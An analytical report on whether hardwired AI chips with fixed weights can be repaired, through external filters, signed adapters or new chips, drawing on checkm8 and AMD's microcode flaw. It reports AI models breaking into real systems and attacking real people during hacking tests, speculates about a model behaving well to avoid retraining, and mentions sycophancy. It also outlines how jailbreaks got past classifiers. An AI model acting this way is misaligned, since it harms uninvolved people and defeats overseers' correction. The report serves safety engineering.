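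METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic favors fixed weights in one respect. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm should stay safe as long as nobody can train it further, whereas a developer's next update may be more capable. But an owner could still make the fixed model more capable by giving it better tools.

### When the discovery comes late

Developers can overlook serious misbehavior for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July 2026. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed.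 It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as severe.

Anthropic could find the fourth case more than half a year late because it had kept the transcripts. The operator of a data center full of hardwired chips could keep and search transcripts too. If the chips are in people's own devices, there may be no transcripts to search, and the developer would depend on owners to notice and report any misbehavior.

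*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. On a sealed chip, monitoring and investigation can reveal a fault in the weights, but no one can then remove it, so more depends on the audits, which may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

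A case from July 2026 suggests that misalignment could be hard to work around without changing a model's weights. During an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched the month before, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

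If a model attacks even where it can say that real people would suffer, adding a statement to the system prompt that the people are real may not stop it. The operator of a sealed chip would then have to rely on filters around the model, or take away its access to the internet and other tools. Those measures could work well, but they would make the model less useful.

Retraining might not solve the problem either. If a model behaves well to avoid further changes, it might pass the tests after retraining as it did before. The surest remedy is to stop using the model. On GPUs, a company can then load a different model onto the same machines, as OpenAI did in about a day. With hardwired chips, it has to switch off the chips and wait for new ones. A company with thousands of them would have a strong financial reason to decide a filter was good enough.

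Fixed weights have some advantages when misbehavior is discovered after release. The model can't retrain itself, and investigators can be sure they are studying the model that misbehaved. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and a developer that often updates its models may no longer run the version that caused an incident. With a hardwired model, investigators could study any working chip from the same production run.

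The harm a concealed fault could cause also depends on where the chip is used. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use of its models than from use inside the company. By that reasoning, a small misaligned model in a household device is less worrying than a powerful one that helps a laboratory build its successors. However, the laboratory could unplug its own chips if it discovered the fault in time.

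## Jailbreaks: updating the filters around a model that cannot change

A jailbreak that works on a hardwired model keeps working for the life of the chip unless something outside the weights blocks it. Companies already rely on outside defenses for models they could retrain. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that they do so because retraining a large model is slow and expensive, which often leaves its safety training months behind the latest jailbreaks, while developers can retrain a separate filter much more often.

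### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of such filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals.

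A language model with no training to refuse then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates new attacks. The researchers use all these examples to fine-tune two more language models as filters. The input classifier checks each request before the guarded model receives it. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer is cut off.

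Neither filter changes the guarded model's weights. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer revises the rules or adds examples, then generates new training text and retrains the filters. This process would work equally well for a model in mask ROM.

### How well the filters have held

Over two months, Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

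A later version that covered only chemical weapons was far less intrusive. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the work, a set of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

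A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two ways past the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a filter reading only the answer. Such tricks also made the model less useful, and two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent.

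The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It caught more but needed more computation, so the researchers put a less demanding filter in front of it to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first filter is a probe. It takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a trained weight and adds up the results. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

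Testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. A flaw counted as high-risk if it let them get answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's answer.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Added computing (older design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
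| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems had too few flaws to rank them against each other, but together they had eight in about a million attempts, less than half the older design's rate. No one found a universal jailbreak in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds about 1 percent to the computation needed. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

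### Repairing a filter, or leaving it alone

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should put less effort into building a filter that withstands everything and more into repairing it quickly. They took six types of jailbreak and gave their system one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per type, and the researchers fine-tuned an input filter on them. Averaged over three guarded models, the success rate fell by 99.6 percent for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6 percent for modified versions. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time with the imitations, compared with about 12 percent without them.

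A developer can't respond to an attack until someone notices it, so Peng and colleagues warn against relying on this method alone where a single harmful answer could do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer has time to step in.

Piet and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak filter works over time without updates. They arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 by date and trained a filter on the first month. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. They then retrained the filter every week, using its own predictions as labels. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. The method depends on attacks changing gradually, because a filter can't learn from its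 own predictions about attacks it never detects.

The people who wrote those jailbreaks were not trying to beat this filter. A filter under deliberate attack can fail much sooner. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week, during which it left them unchanged. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their work was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. In normal service, Anthropic would also have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers.

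### Claude Fable 5: sending risky requests to a weaker model

A filter can redirect a request instead of ending the conversation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its filters sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The filters covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In more than 95 percent of sessions, no request was redirected. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress toward one in a short test.

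On the same day, Anthropic gave a small group of security specialists Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking filters lifted. A company could do the same with hardwired chips, making one chip for both groups of customers and changing only the filters around it.

Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards repeatedly over the next two months. One set was invisible to users at launch. Two days later, the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a company apology that promised to replace it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Then Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that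 blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic restored access on July 1. It said the danger had been slight because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work, and Fable 5's biology filter had been too broad from the start. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained that filter. Biology requests then triggered about 85 percent fewer switches, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A broad filter can also lower a model's test scores. With its safeguards active, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93 percent to 56 percent, according to the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

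Routing requires a second model. An operator with hardwired chips could use the previous generation, which would be a reason to keep old chips running. A consumer device would need a second chip or an internet connection.

### Who can keep the filter current

In the developer's own data center, the operator could update the filters around a hardwired model, as Anthropic did around Fable 5. However, the filter that needs the least computing may not be available, because it uses a probe that needs the model's internal numbers, which stay on the chip in the HC1. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, two-stage filtering without a probe takes about eight times as much computing as that filter, or roughly 8 percent of the computing used by the guarded model.

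That percentage also assumes that the filter and the model run on similar hardware. If a hardwired chip cuts the model's power use to a tenth and the filter stays on a GPU, the filter will use about 80 percent as much power as the model. The operator could avoid this by running the filter on a hardwired chip too and loading its trained changes as an adapter, which can still be revised.

A customer that runs the chips on its own servers can install the developer's new filters, but the developer may not learn of the attacks those filters need to block. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks. A hospital might not agree to share its patients' conversations for that purpose. The developer could instead collect jailbreaks from its other customers and from paid testers, and use them to update the filters it sends to every customer.

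On a device, updates help only owners who want to keep the filter, such as a school whose students try jailbreaks they found online. The developer could send the school a new filter long before it could send a new chip.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak can get a higher rating if no fix is likely soon. The same jailbreak could therefore rate higher on a user's device than in a data center. But the scale also measures what an attacker gains over tools that are already available. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find a famous software flaw is serious while no other tool can find the flaw, and rates 0 once every scanner can. A hardwired model never improves, so jailbreaks of its hacking abilities should become less serious as public tools overtake it.

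### Building the filter into the chip

A manufacturer could stop owners from removing the filter by building it into the circuitry between the model and the chip's output. The chip would also have to select the tokens, because an owner who received the model's raw token scores could read the answer before the filter blocked it.

Such a filter would age as Piet and colleagues' unrepaired one did, but over the whole life of the device. Attackers could also study it in private, with no operator to notice repeated attempts or close their accounts. Participants in Anthropic's public trial held about 300,000 chats in a week. If each takes 500 tokens, an HC1 could generate that many in

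300,000 × 500 / 17,000 ≈ 8,800 seconds,

or about two and a half hours. People would still have to think of promising strategies, but a program could try out the variations.

Mistakes in the filter would be permanent too. In Sharma and colleagues' prototype, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic could correct that error, and it has narrowed an overcautious filter for biology, but a manufacturer could do neither once the filter was built into a chip. The manufacturer might therefore choose a permissive threshold to avoid annoying customers for years, which would let more attacks through.

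A compromise would be to hardwire everything except the filter's weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that reads all 32 layers would need 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, as many as a rank-16 adapter for one of the model's square tables. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe on a larger model let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks in a set of recorded exchanges. Unlike an adapter, a probe connected only to a stop switch can't change what the model writes, so writable memory for the probe would let the developer improve the filter without also letting the owner fine-tune the model.

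An owner who could write to that memory might still disable the filter by setting all its weights to zero. The chip could prevent this by accepting only probes signed by the developer, but it could not make the owner install new ones.

### Faults that a filter can't repair

A filter can block only what it can detect from the conversation or the model's internal state. This is often not enough to stop criminal hacking, because professionals and criminals make the same requests. Anthropic observes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose authorization. It therefore blocks such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. A data center can check a customer's identity and relax the filters for that account. A chip in a private device can't reliably check who is using it, so its filter must either block professionals along with criminals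 or allow both.

Filters are also poorly suited to faults that affect most of a model's answers. A filter that blocked every flattering reply from GPT-4o in April 2025 might have left some ChatGPT users with few replies. To catch subtly wrong medical advice, a filter would have to work out the right answer, and one that could do so reliably would be a better medical model than the one on the chip.

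A filter that detects a bad answer can't replace it with a good one. Sending the request to a weaker model helps if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability, as with Fable 5. If the hardwired model gives bad advice because it lacks knowledge or was badly trained, the request has to go to a better model, and the operator has to pay for hardware that can run it.

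## Flaws in read-only boot code and in signed processor updates

A signed adapter could repair some faults that a filter can't, if the chip accepts adapters only from the right source. Phone and processor makers have used similar checks for years, and two failures are well documented. Apple could not repair an error in its phones' startup code because the code was in read-only memory. AMD's processors accepted forged updates because their signature check was weak.

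### checkm8 and Apple's boot ROM

When someone turns on an iPhone, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a short program stored in read-only memory. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the factory puts this code in the chip during fabrication, and the device trusts it without checking it. The boot ROM contains a public key to verify Apple's signature on the next program, the bootloader, which then verifies the operating system. Apple can update the later programs but not the boot ROM.

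In September 2019 a researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8, a way to exploit an error in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. An attacker can use it to run their own code as the device starts. The error affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X, along with some iPads, iPod Touches, Apple Watches and Apple TVs. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion describe it in a note for CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws.

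The attacker exploits the boot ROM without rewriting it, by sending the fixed code an input that it mishandles, much as a jailbreak does with a fixed model. Apple cannot rewrite the ROM either, so Hatleback and colleagues knew of no sure remedy except replacing the device.

Apple's newer chips were not vulnerable. axi0mX's attack combined several bugs, and iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained* quotes the researcher's view that it failed on those chips because Apple had fixed some of the bugs. But two then-current products, the iPod touch and the new 10.2-inch iPad, still used the older A10 chip.

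### What limited the harm

An attacker using checkm8 must have the device in hand, connect it to a computer and start it in a special mode, so the attack can't spread over the internet. Its effects also disappear when the device restarts, and Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* notes that the attacker has to repeat the attack each time.

A second safeguard is the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the keys to the user's data. Apple designed it in anticipation of another boot ROM flaw, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), and it uses counters and delays to prevent rapid passcode guessing. A thief using checkm8 would still need the passcode or fingerprint to read protected data.

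Apple later used an update to strengthen this protection. The developers of checkra1n, a tool based on checkm8, found that in iOS 14 the Secure Enclave deliberately crashes the device if the device started in the special mode and the Secure Enclave then receives a request to decrypt user data. The change applied to phones and iPads with the A10 chip or later. The developers soon used a separate flaw to take control of the Secure Enclave on A10 chips, which let them switch off the new defense.

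All of this protects an owner from a thief, but it does much less to stop an owner who wants to jailbreak the phone, that is, remove Apple's restrictions on software. The owner has the phone, knows the passcode and can repeat the attack after every restart. Someone who buys a hardwired chip to misuse it is in the same position.

Affected devices have stayed in use for a long time. Apple issued a security update for that same 10.2-inch iPad on October 26, 2026, seven years after checkm8 appeared (Arntz, *Have an older iPhone or iPad?*, 2026). The iPhone 8 and iPhone X received one in May (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 16.7.16 and iPadOS 16.7.16*, 2026). *Apple Releases New Versions of iOS for Older iPhones* (MacRumors, 2026) mentions an update for the iPhone 5s, which also has the flaw, released 13 years after the phone's launch.

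Apple could keep fixing other problems on these devices because the boot ROM is a tiny part of their software. On a hardwired chip, the fixed weights produce most of the behavior that might need fixing.

In June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift published a similar exploit for the next two generations, the A12 and A13. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it too requires physical access and that no software update can remove the flaw, though chips from the A14 onward appear to be safe. One affected phone, the iPhone 11, still receives new versions of iOS. TechSpot notes that the two exploits together cover every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. Apple shipped exploitable errors in this code in nine consecutive generations of chips, although it knew that it could not correct the code after manufacture.

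### How AMD's signature check failed

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that determines how it carries out a program's instructions. The basic version is in read-only memory (ROM). Updates go into the processor each time the computer starts and disappear when it shuts down, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. Manufacturers use these updates to correct faults in processors they have already sold. Intel, for example, used microcode updates to reduce the danger from Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to access.

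This arrangement closely resembles a signed-adapter chip, with a large fixed part, a small writable memory that modifies it, and a signature check on whatever enters that memory. AMD uses the RSA signature system. In simplified form, AMD first reduces an update m to a short fingerprint, or hash, H(m), then uses a private key to compute a signature s. The processor has the matching public key, which consists of two numbers, n and e. It accepts the update if

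sᵉ mod n = H(m).

Only someone with the private key can produce an s that fits a given fingerprint. But the equation contains the fingerprint, not the update, so if an attacker can construct a different update with the same fingerprint, AMD's signature is valid for that one too. The system is therefore secure only if nobody can find two updates with the same fingerprint.

AMD had computed the fingerprints with CMAC, a function meant instead to let people who share a secret key detect changes to a message. Anyone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same result. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who found the flaw. Every processor needs the CMAC key for the check, so an attacker who extracts it from one processor can defeat the check on all the others that use the same key. AMD had used the same key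 from its first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth.

The researchers obtained the key and made updates that passed the check. They thought it safe to assume that such a key would eventually be discovered, since an attacker could read it from the ROM with an electron microscope or infer it from the processor's power use. Li discusses both methods as ways to steal a hardwired model's weights.

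### What an attacker could load, and how AMD repaired the check

An attacker needs administrator rights on the computer itself to use the flaw. Rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, are not enough. The attacker can then load any microcode. Solar Designer reports that Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The researchers also made the instruction mark the number as invalid, so that correctly written software would ignore it. An attacker could leave out that precaution and make encryption keys predictable.

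The flaw matters more in cloud computing than on an ordinary computer, where an administrator can already do almost anything. AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine to protect it even from the company running the server. AMD says malicious microcode could expose or alter the data inside. According to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), AMD had received no reports of anyone using the attack.

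Google reported the flaw (CVE-2024-56161) on September 25, 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17. In January 2025, the computer maker ASUS partly revealed the flaw by mentioning the fix on a support page. Google and AMD announced the flaw on February 3, and in April AMD added fifth-generation Zen processors to the list of affected products.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. AMD could do this because its checking routine, unlike Apple's boot ROM, can be updated. The new routine has to be in place before anyone can load a forged update, so it comes with the BIOS, the startup software supplied by the computer's manufacturer.

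Many owners therefore depend on a manufacturer that may be slow to act. Ubuntu's security notice *EntrySign* (April 2026) warns that updating the operating system is not enough, because a computer with an old BIOS can't verify microcode updates in the new format. AMD prepared the last compatible version in October 2025, and these computers will get nothing newer until their owners install a new BIOS. With older system software, they may fall back to the microcode that came with the BIOS. On AMD's two oldest affected generations of server processors, the fix also removed the ability to load microcode while the machine is running.

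Cloud customers can check whether a server has the fix, because the processor produces a signed report of the versions it is running. A developer could request similar reports from hardwired chips, but owners could keep their chips offline.

### Designing a signed-adapter chip

With a signed-adapter chip, a key holder approves adapters by signing them with a private key. The key holder would normally be the developer, although governments might want a say over exported chips. The chip needs only the public key, so it contains no secret that would let a thief forge signatures. AMD's processors did contain such a secret because AMD chose to use CMAC.

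The signature check belongs in the chip's fixed circuitry, since the owner controls the host and could remove a check that ran there. The chip should copy the whole adapter into its own memory, check that copy, and then block further writes to it. Otherwise the host could submit an approved adapter and replace it after the check. The check need not be slow, since a circuit that hashes one gigabyte per second would process an 84-megabyte adapter in less than a tenth of a second.

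If the host can load trained prefixes into the key-value cache, the check has to cover those too. The check would accomplish little on a chip like Li's, because the owner can imitate an adapter through the host.

A signature check alone doesn't stop an owner from reloading an old adapter, because the old signature remains valid. If the developer issues version 5 to close a dangerous gap in version 4, an owner who prefers the gap could load version 4 again. The chip can prevent this with fuses, tiny links that it can burn but not restore. Each adapter carries a version number. When the chip accepts a higher number, it burns a fuse, and from then on it rejects anything lower. If version 5 turns out to be worse, as GPT-4o's April 2025 update did, the developer can sign the contents of version 4 again as version 6.

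Apple uses a different method for its operating systems. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how a device sends Apple's server its unique identification number and a single-use random number. The server's approval is valid only for that device and that request, so nobody can save it and use it later to install an old version. But every update requires a connection to Apple. If a hardwired model used the same method and its developer went out of business, customers could no longer load even a good adapter.

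Neither method forces an owner to install a new adapter. A chip that has never received version 5 will keep accepting version 4. The developer could make approvals expire, but the chip would need a clock that the owner can't set. The chip could instead count the tokens it generates and require a new approval after a set number. An HC1 running continuously would reach a limit of 44 billion tokens in about 30 days, but a household device might take years.

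### When there is no valid adapter

SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip has to reload its adapter at every start. The host can withhold the adapter file or supply a damaged one, and the designer has to decide what the chip does in either case.

If an iPhone can't verify its startup software, it won't start normally, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it. By contrast, an AMD processor without an update runs on its original microcode, which still contains the faults. A hardwired chip designed like AMD's would run its original model, so owners could undo any repair by leaving out the adapter. One designed like Apple's wouldn't run without a valid adapter, so a damaged file could put a hospital's assistant out of service.

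*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), a US government standard for the software built into devices, calls for protection, detection, and rapid and secure recovery. A hardwired chip could meet the recovery goal by keeping its last accepted adapter in flash memory, which retains data without power. The chip would check the stored copy at each start and use it whenever the host supplied nothing better. This requires an extra component but prevents most of the accidental failures.

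The version fuses can also determine when the chip may run without an adapter. A new chip, with no fuses burned, would run its original model. Once it accepted its first safety repair, it would burn a fuse and require an adapter from then on. The developer could have the chip burn fuses only for repairs to serious faults, so owners could still refuse an update that changed the model's tone.

### If the key leaks or the check is flawed

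Someone with a stolen private key can sign any adapter, and every chip with the matching public key will accept it, so for that person the chip becomes an open-adapter design. They could also sign the tens of thousands of trial versions needed to train an adapter on the chip itself.

The factory can prepare for the theft of a private key by putting several public keys in each chip, with fuses for retiring them. The developer would keep the spare private keys offline and, after a leak, send an order to retire the stolen key. But an owner who wants to use the stolen key will not pass the order on to the chip.

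The thief could also use these defenses against the developer. If the stolen key were enough to retire the others, the thief could retire all of them. The thief could also sign an adapter with the highest possible version number, and the chip would then reject every later repair. To prevent both attacks, the chip could require a second key for retiring keys and limit how far one adapter can raise the version number.

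A flaw in the signature check could be worse than a leaked key, because spare keys don't help if the chip accepts unsigned adapters. If the check is entirely in fixed circuitry, the flaw lasts as long as the chip, as with checkm8. The designer could make the check updatable, as AMD's is, but then its update path also needs protection. An update would also help only on chips where someone installed it, and a malicious owner has no reason to install it.

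A simple check has a better chance of being right the first time. Both of Apple's flaws were in how its chips handled USB data, and they let an attacker take control before the signature check could stop them. A hardwired chip could avoid much of this risk by accepting adapters only in one fixed size and format, with no startup software that interprets commands. AMD's mistake was its choice of hash function, and a designer can avoid that mistake by using a standard hash function that outside experts have studied.

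The manufacturer could include a fuse that, when burned, permanently disconnects the adapter memory. As a last resort, a hospital that learned of a flaw could burn the fuse and turn its chips into sealed ones. The hospital would lose every repair made by adapter, so burning the fuse makes sense only if the original model is good enough to run alone.

Even if the check fails completely, the weights in the ROM do not change. An intruder's adapter disappears when the power goes off, and the hospital can load a good one at the next start, although it would also have to secure the host. An attacker who owns the chip can reload a malicious adapter as often as they like, and can make any change to the model's behavior that an adapter can make.

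### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Engineers can say exactly what was wrong in both precedents. The boot ROM had a "use-after-free" error, meaning that its code kept using a piece of memory after giving it up. AMD's processors used the wrong function to compute a fingerprint. In each case, engineers could write a correct version and confirm that the known attack no longer worked.

GPT-4o's flattery had no such location, since no single weight was wrong. OpenAI could describe the behavior it wanted only through examples and scores. A developer who trains an adapter to correct a fault like this can measure the result only by sampling the model's answers. A good result can be misleading. Zou and colleagues' adapter scored well, but human testers often got past it.

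An adapter can also affect answers that needed no correction. The correction B(Ax) applies to every input in which A detects any of its features, and training rarely confines those features to one subject. After repairing the model's medical advice, the developer would need to retest its programming and arithmetic. The host could limit the side effects by loading the adapter only for medical conversations, but the repair would then depend on the host recognizing every medical question.

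Repeated repairs are another difficulty. A software company can fix one error this month and another the next, and usually keep both fixes. Two adapters add up to

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

which can have a rank of 32 if each has a rank of 16. If the chip has room only for rank 16, the developer has to train a single adapter that makes both repairs, and may have to weaken the first to fit in the second. A developer who expects ten years of repairs would want much more adapter memory than the first one needs.

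A valid signature also doesn't show that an adapter is good. OpenAI made and approved the GPT-4o update, so a chip that runs only adapters signed by the developer would have accepted it. The check blocks adapters from outsiders, but users still depend on the developer's judgment and testing.

The comparison with boot code makes partial repairs to a model look less useful than they are. A partial fix to boot code may give no protection, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. If an adapter makes a model give dangerous medical advice a tenth as often, its ordinary users are much safer. The adapter offers less protection against someone who wants a harmful answer, since they can keep trying prompts until one works.

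## Replacing the chip instead of the weights: two research designs

If an adapter, a prompt or a filter can't repair a hardwired model well enough, the maker has to build a new chip with better weights. How often the maker can afford to replace the chip depends largely on how much of the old design it can reuse.

Liu and colleagues planned for such replacements in their Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit, a set of 16 chips that together run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The design has no adapter memory, though they list it as a possible extension. For now, the only way to correct the hardwired weights is a re-spin, a new version of the chips with some layers changed.

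### Putting the weights in the upper wires

A factory builds a chip by making the transistors first, then adding layers of metal wiring on top. It prints the layers through masks, and in the 5-nanometer process that Liu and colleagues chose, a full set of 70 masks costs about $30 million. Each of the 16 chips holds a different part of the model, so giving each chip its own set would cost about $480 million.

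The design avoids most of this expense by making the chips identical up to the seventh metal layer and putting the weights in the wires of layers 8 to 11. Each neuron has 16 regions, and the region that an input's wire leads to determines that input's weight. Changing the weight therefore means running the wire to a different region, which leaves the transistors underneath unchanged.

The regions must have room for any new set of weights. A neuron in gpt-oss has 2,880 inputs, and a retrained model might send 300 of them to a region that used to receive 150. Liu and colleagues therefore give each neuron 106 small counters with 32 inputs each, and let the upper wires assign counters to regions. If every counter were full, 90 would be enough. The other 16 are there because each region may have one counter that is only partly filled.

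Using the upper layers also reduces the cost of the masks. The finest patterns, near the bottom of the chip, require extreme ultraviolet light, and masks for it cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The upper wires are coarse enough to make with older equipment. All 16 chips can share 60 of the 70 masks, including all the expensive ones, which brings the total mask cost down to about $65 million.

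For a new set of weights, the factory needs ten new masks for each of the 16 chips. These 160 masks cost about $37 million, or roughly $230,000 each. The factory can stock wafers with the lower layers already finished and add only the upper wiring.

The new model must have the same number of layers and the same table sizes as the old one. Retraining gpt-oss to remove a fault would not change its structure, so this requirement does not prevent repairs. A developer who wanted to switch to a model with a different structure would have to pay for a new chip design.

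### What a repair costs

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated that the first version would cost $184 million and each re-spin $44.3 million, including manufacturing and testing. They compared the three-year total with that of a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Cost over three years, in millions of dollars | Hardwired chips | GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, including design and masks | 184 | 300 |
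| Servers and networking | 2 | 150 |
| Data-center building and equipment | 0.04 | 35 |
| Electricity | 0.19 | 45.4 |
| **Total without updates** | **186.2** | **530.4** |
| Each change of weights | 44.3 | 0 |

The difference between the totals would pay for

(530.4 − 186.2) / 44.3 ≈ 7.8 re-spins.

The operator could therefore re-spin the chips with new weights at most seven times in three years, or about once every five months, and still spend less than the GPU cluster costs. By this estimate, the operator could afford updates far more often than the once a year that Liu and colleagues assume.

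The paper's January 2026 revision puts the initial cost lower, at $59 million to $124 million. If a re-spin still costs $44.3 million and the other costs stay the same, the operator could afford nine or ten re-spins.

This result could change a great deal depending on the size and output of the hardwired installation. The costs are for one installation, which Liu and colleagues describe in some places as a single system and in others as a rack of eight. The power and speed figures match eight systems, which would produce 4.4 times as much text as the GPU cluster. For an operator who needs that much text, the hardwired chips are an even better bargain. With yearly updates, they would generate 8.57 times as much text per dollar as the cluster.

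However, the comparison assumes that each GPU generates only 45 tokens per second. The hardwired system reaches its top speed by processing up to 216 conversations at once, and GPUs also generate far more tokens in total when they serve many users together. If each GPU generated about 390 tokens per second (8.57 × 45), the hardwired chips would lose their advantage even with yearly updates. A busy GPU can exceed that speed, so the figure of seven re-spins is optimistic.

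At $44.3 million per correction, a company would be tempted to leave a moderate fault unfixed, or to wait until it had several to fix at once.

Waiting for the next scheduled order lengthens the delay, and spending more can do little to shorten manufacturing. Suppose that the company orders new chips every five months and that production takes two months, as Taalas says it does for the HC1. If a fault were found at a random time, the company would wait an average of two and a half months for the next order, then two more for the chips. It could order immediately, but even with an unlimited budget it would have to wait the two months. Production might take longer for the design by Liu and colleagues, which changes ten masks on each of 16 chips, whereas Taalas changes two metal layers on one.

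### Replacing a million devices

These estimates are for chips in one data center. In a fleet of consumer devices, the masks become a minor expense because their cost is spread across all the devices. Liu and colleagues estimate an initial cost of $38 million for a chip with the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, or $38 per device if a company sold a million. But a repair would also require manufacturing, delivering and fitting a million new chips, and every owner would have to cooperate.

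Intel faced this problem in 1994, when customers learned that its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The processor divided in steps, as people do in long division, and at each step it used a table built into its circuitry. Five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2. Most divisions still came out right, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

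Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed such errors while studying prime numbers and told others about them in October. Intel had already found the flaw and was preparing a corrected chip. It calculated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, and at first it offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. This angered the public, and IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. On December 20, Intel agreed to replace any affected Pentium for free. It took a charge of $475 million to cover replacements and unsold stock, although only a small fraction of owners asked for a new chip.

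Most owners had little reason to replace the chip, since the flaw hardly affected them. Programmers had also found an exact workaround. Only certain divisors caused errors, so software could check for them and multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which avoided the faulty entries without changing the answer. A hardwired model's faults seldom follow such a simple rule, so its owners would have more reason to replace the chip.

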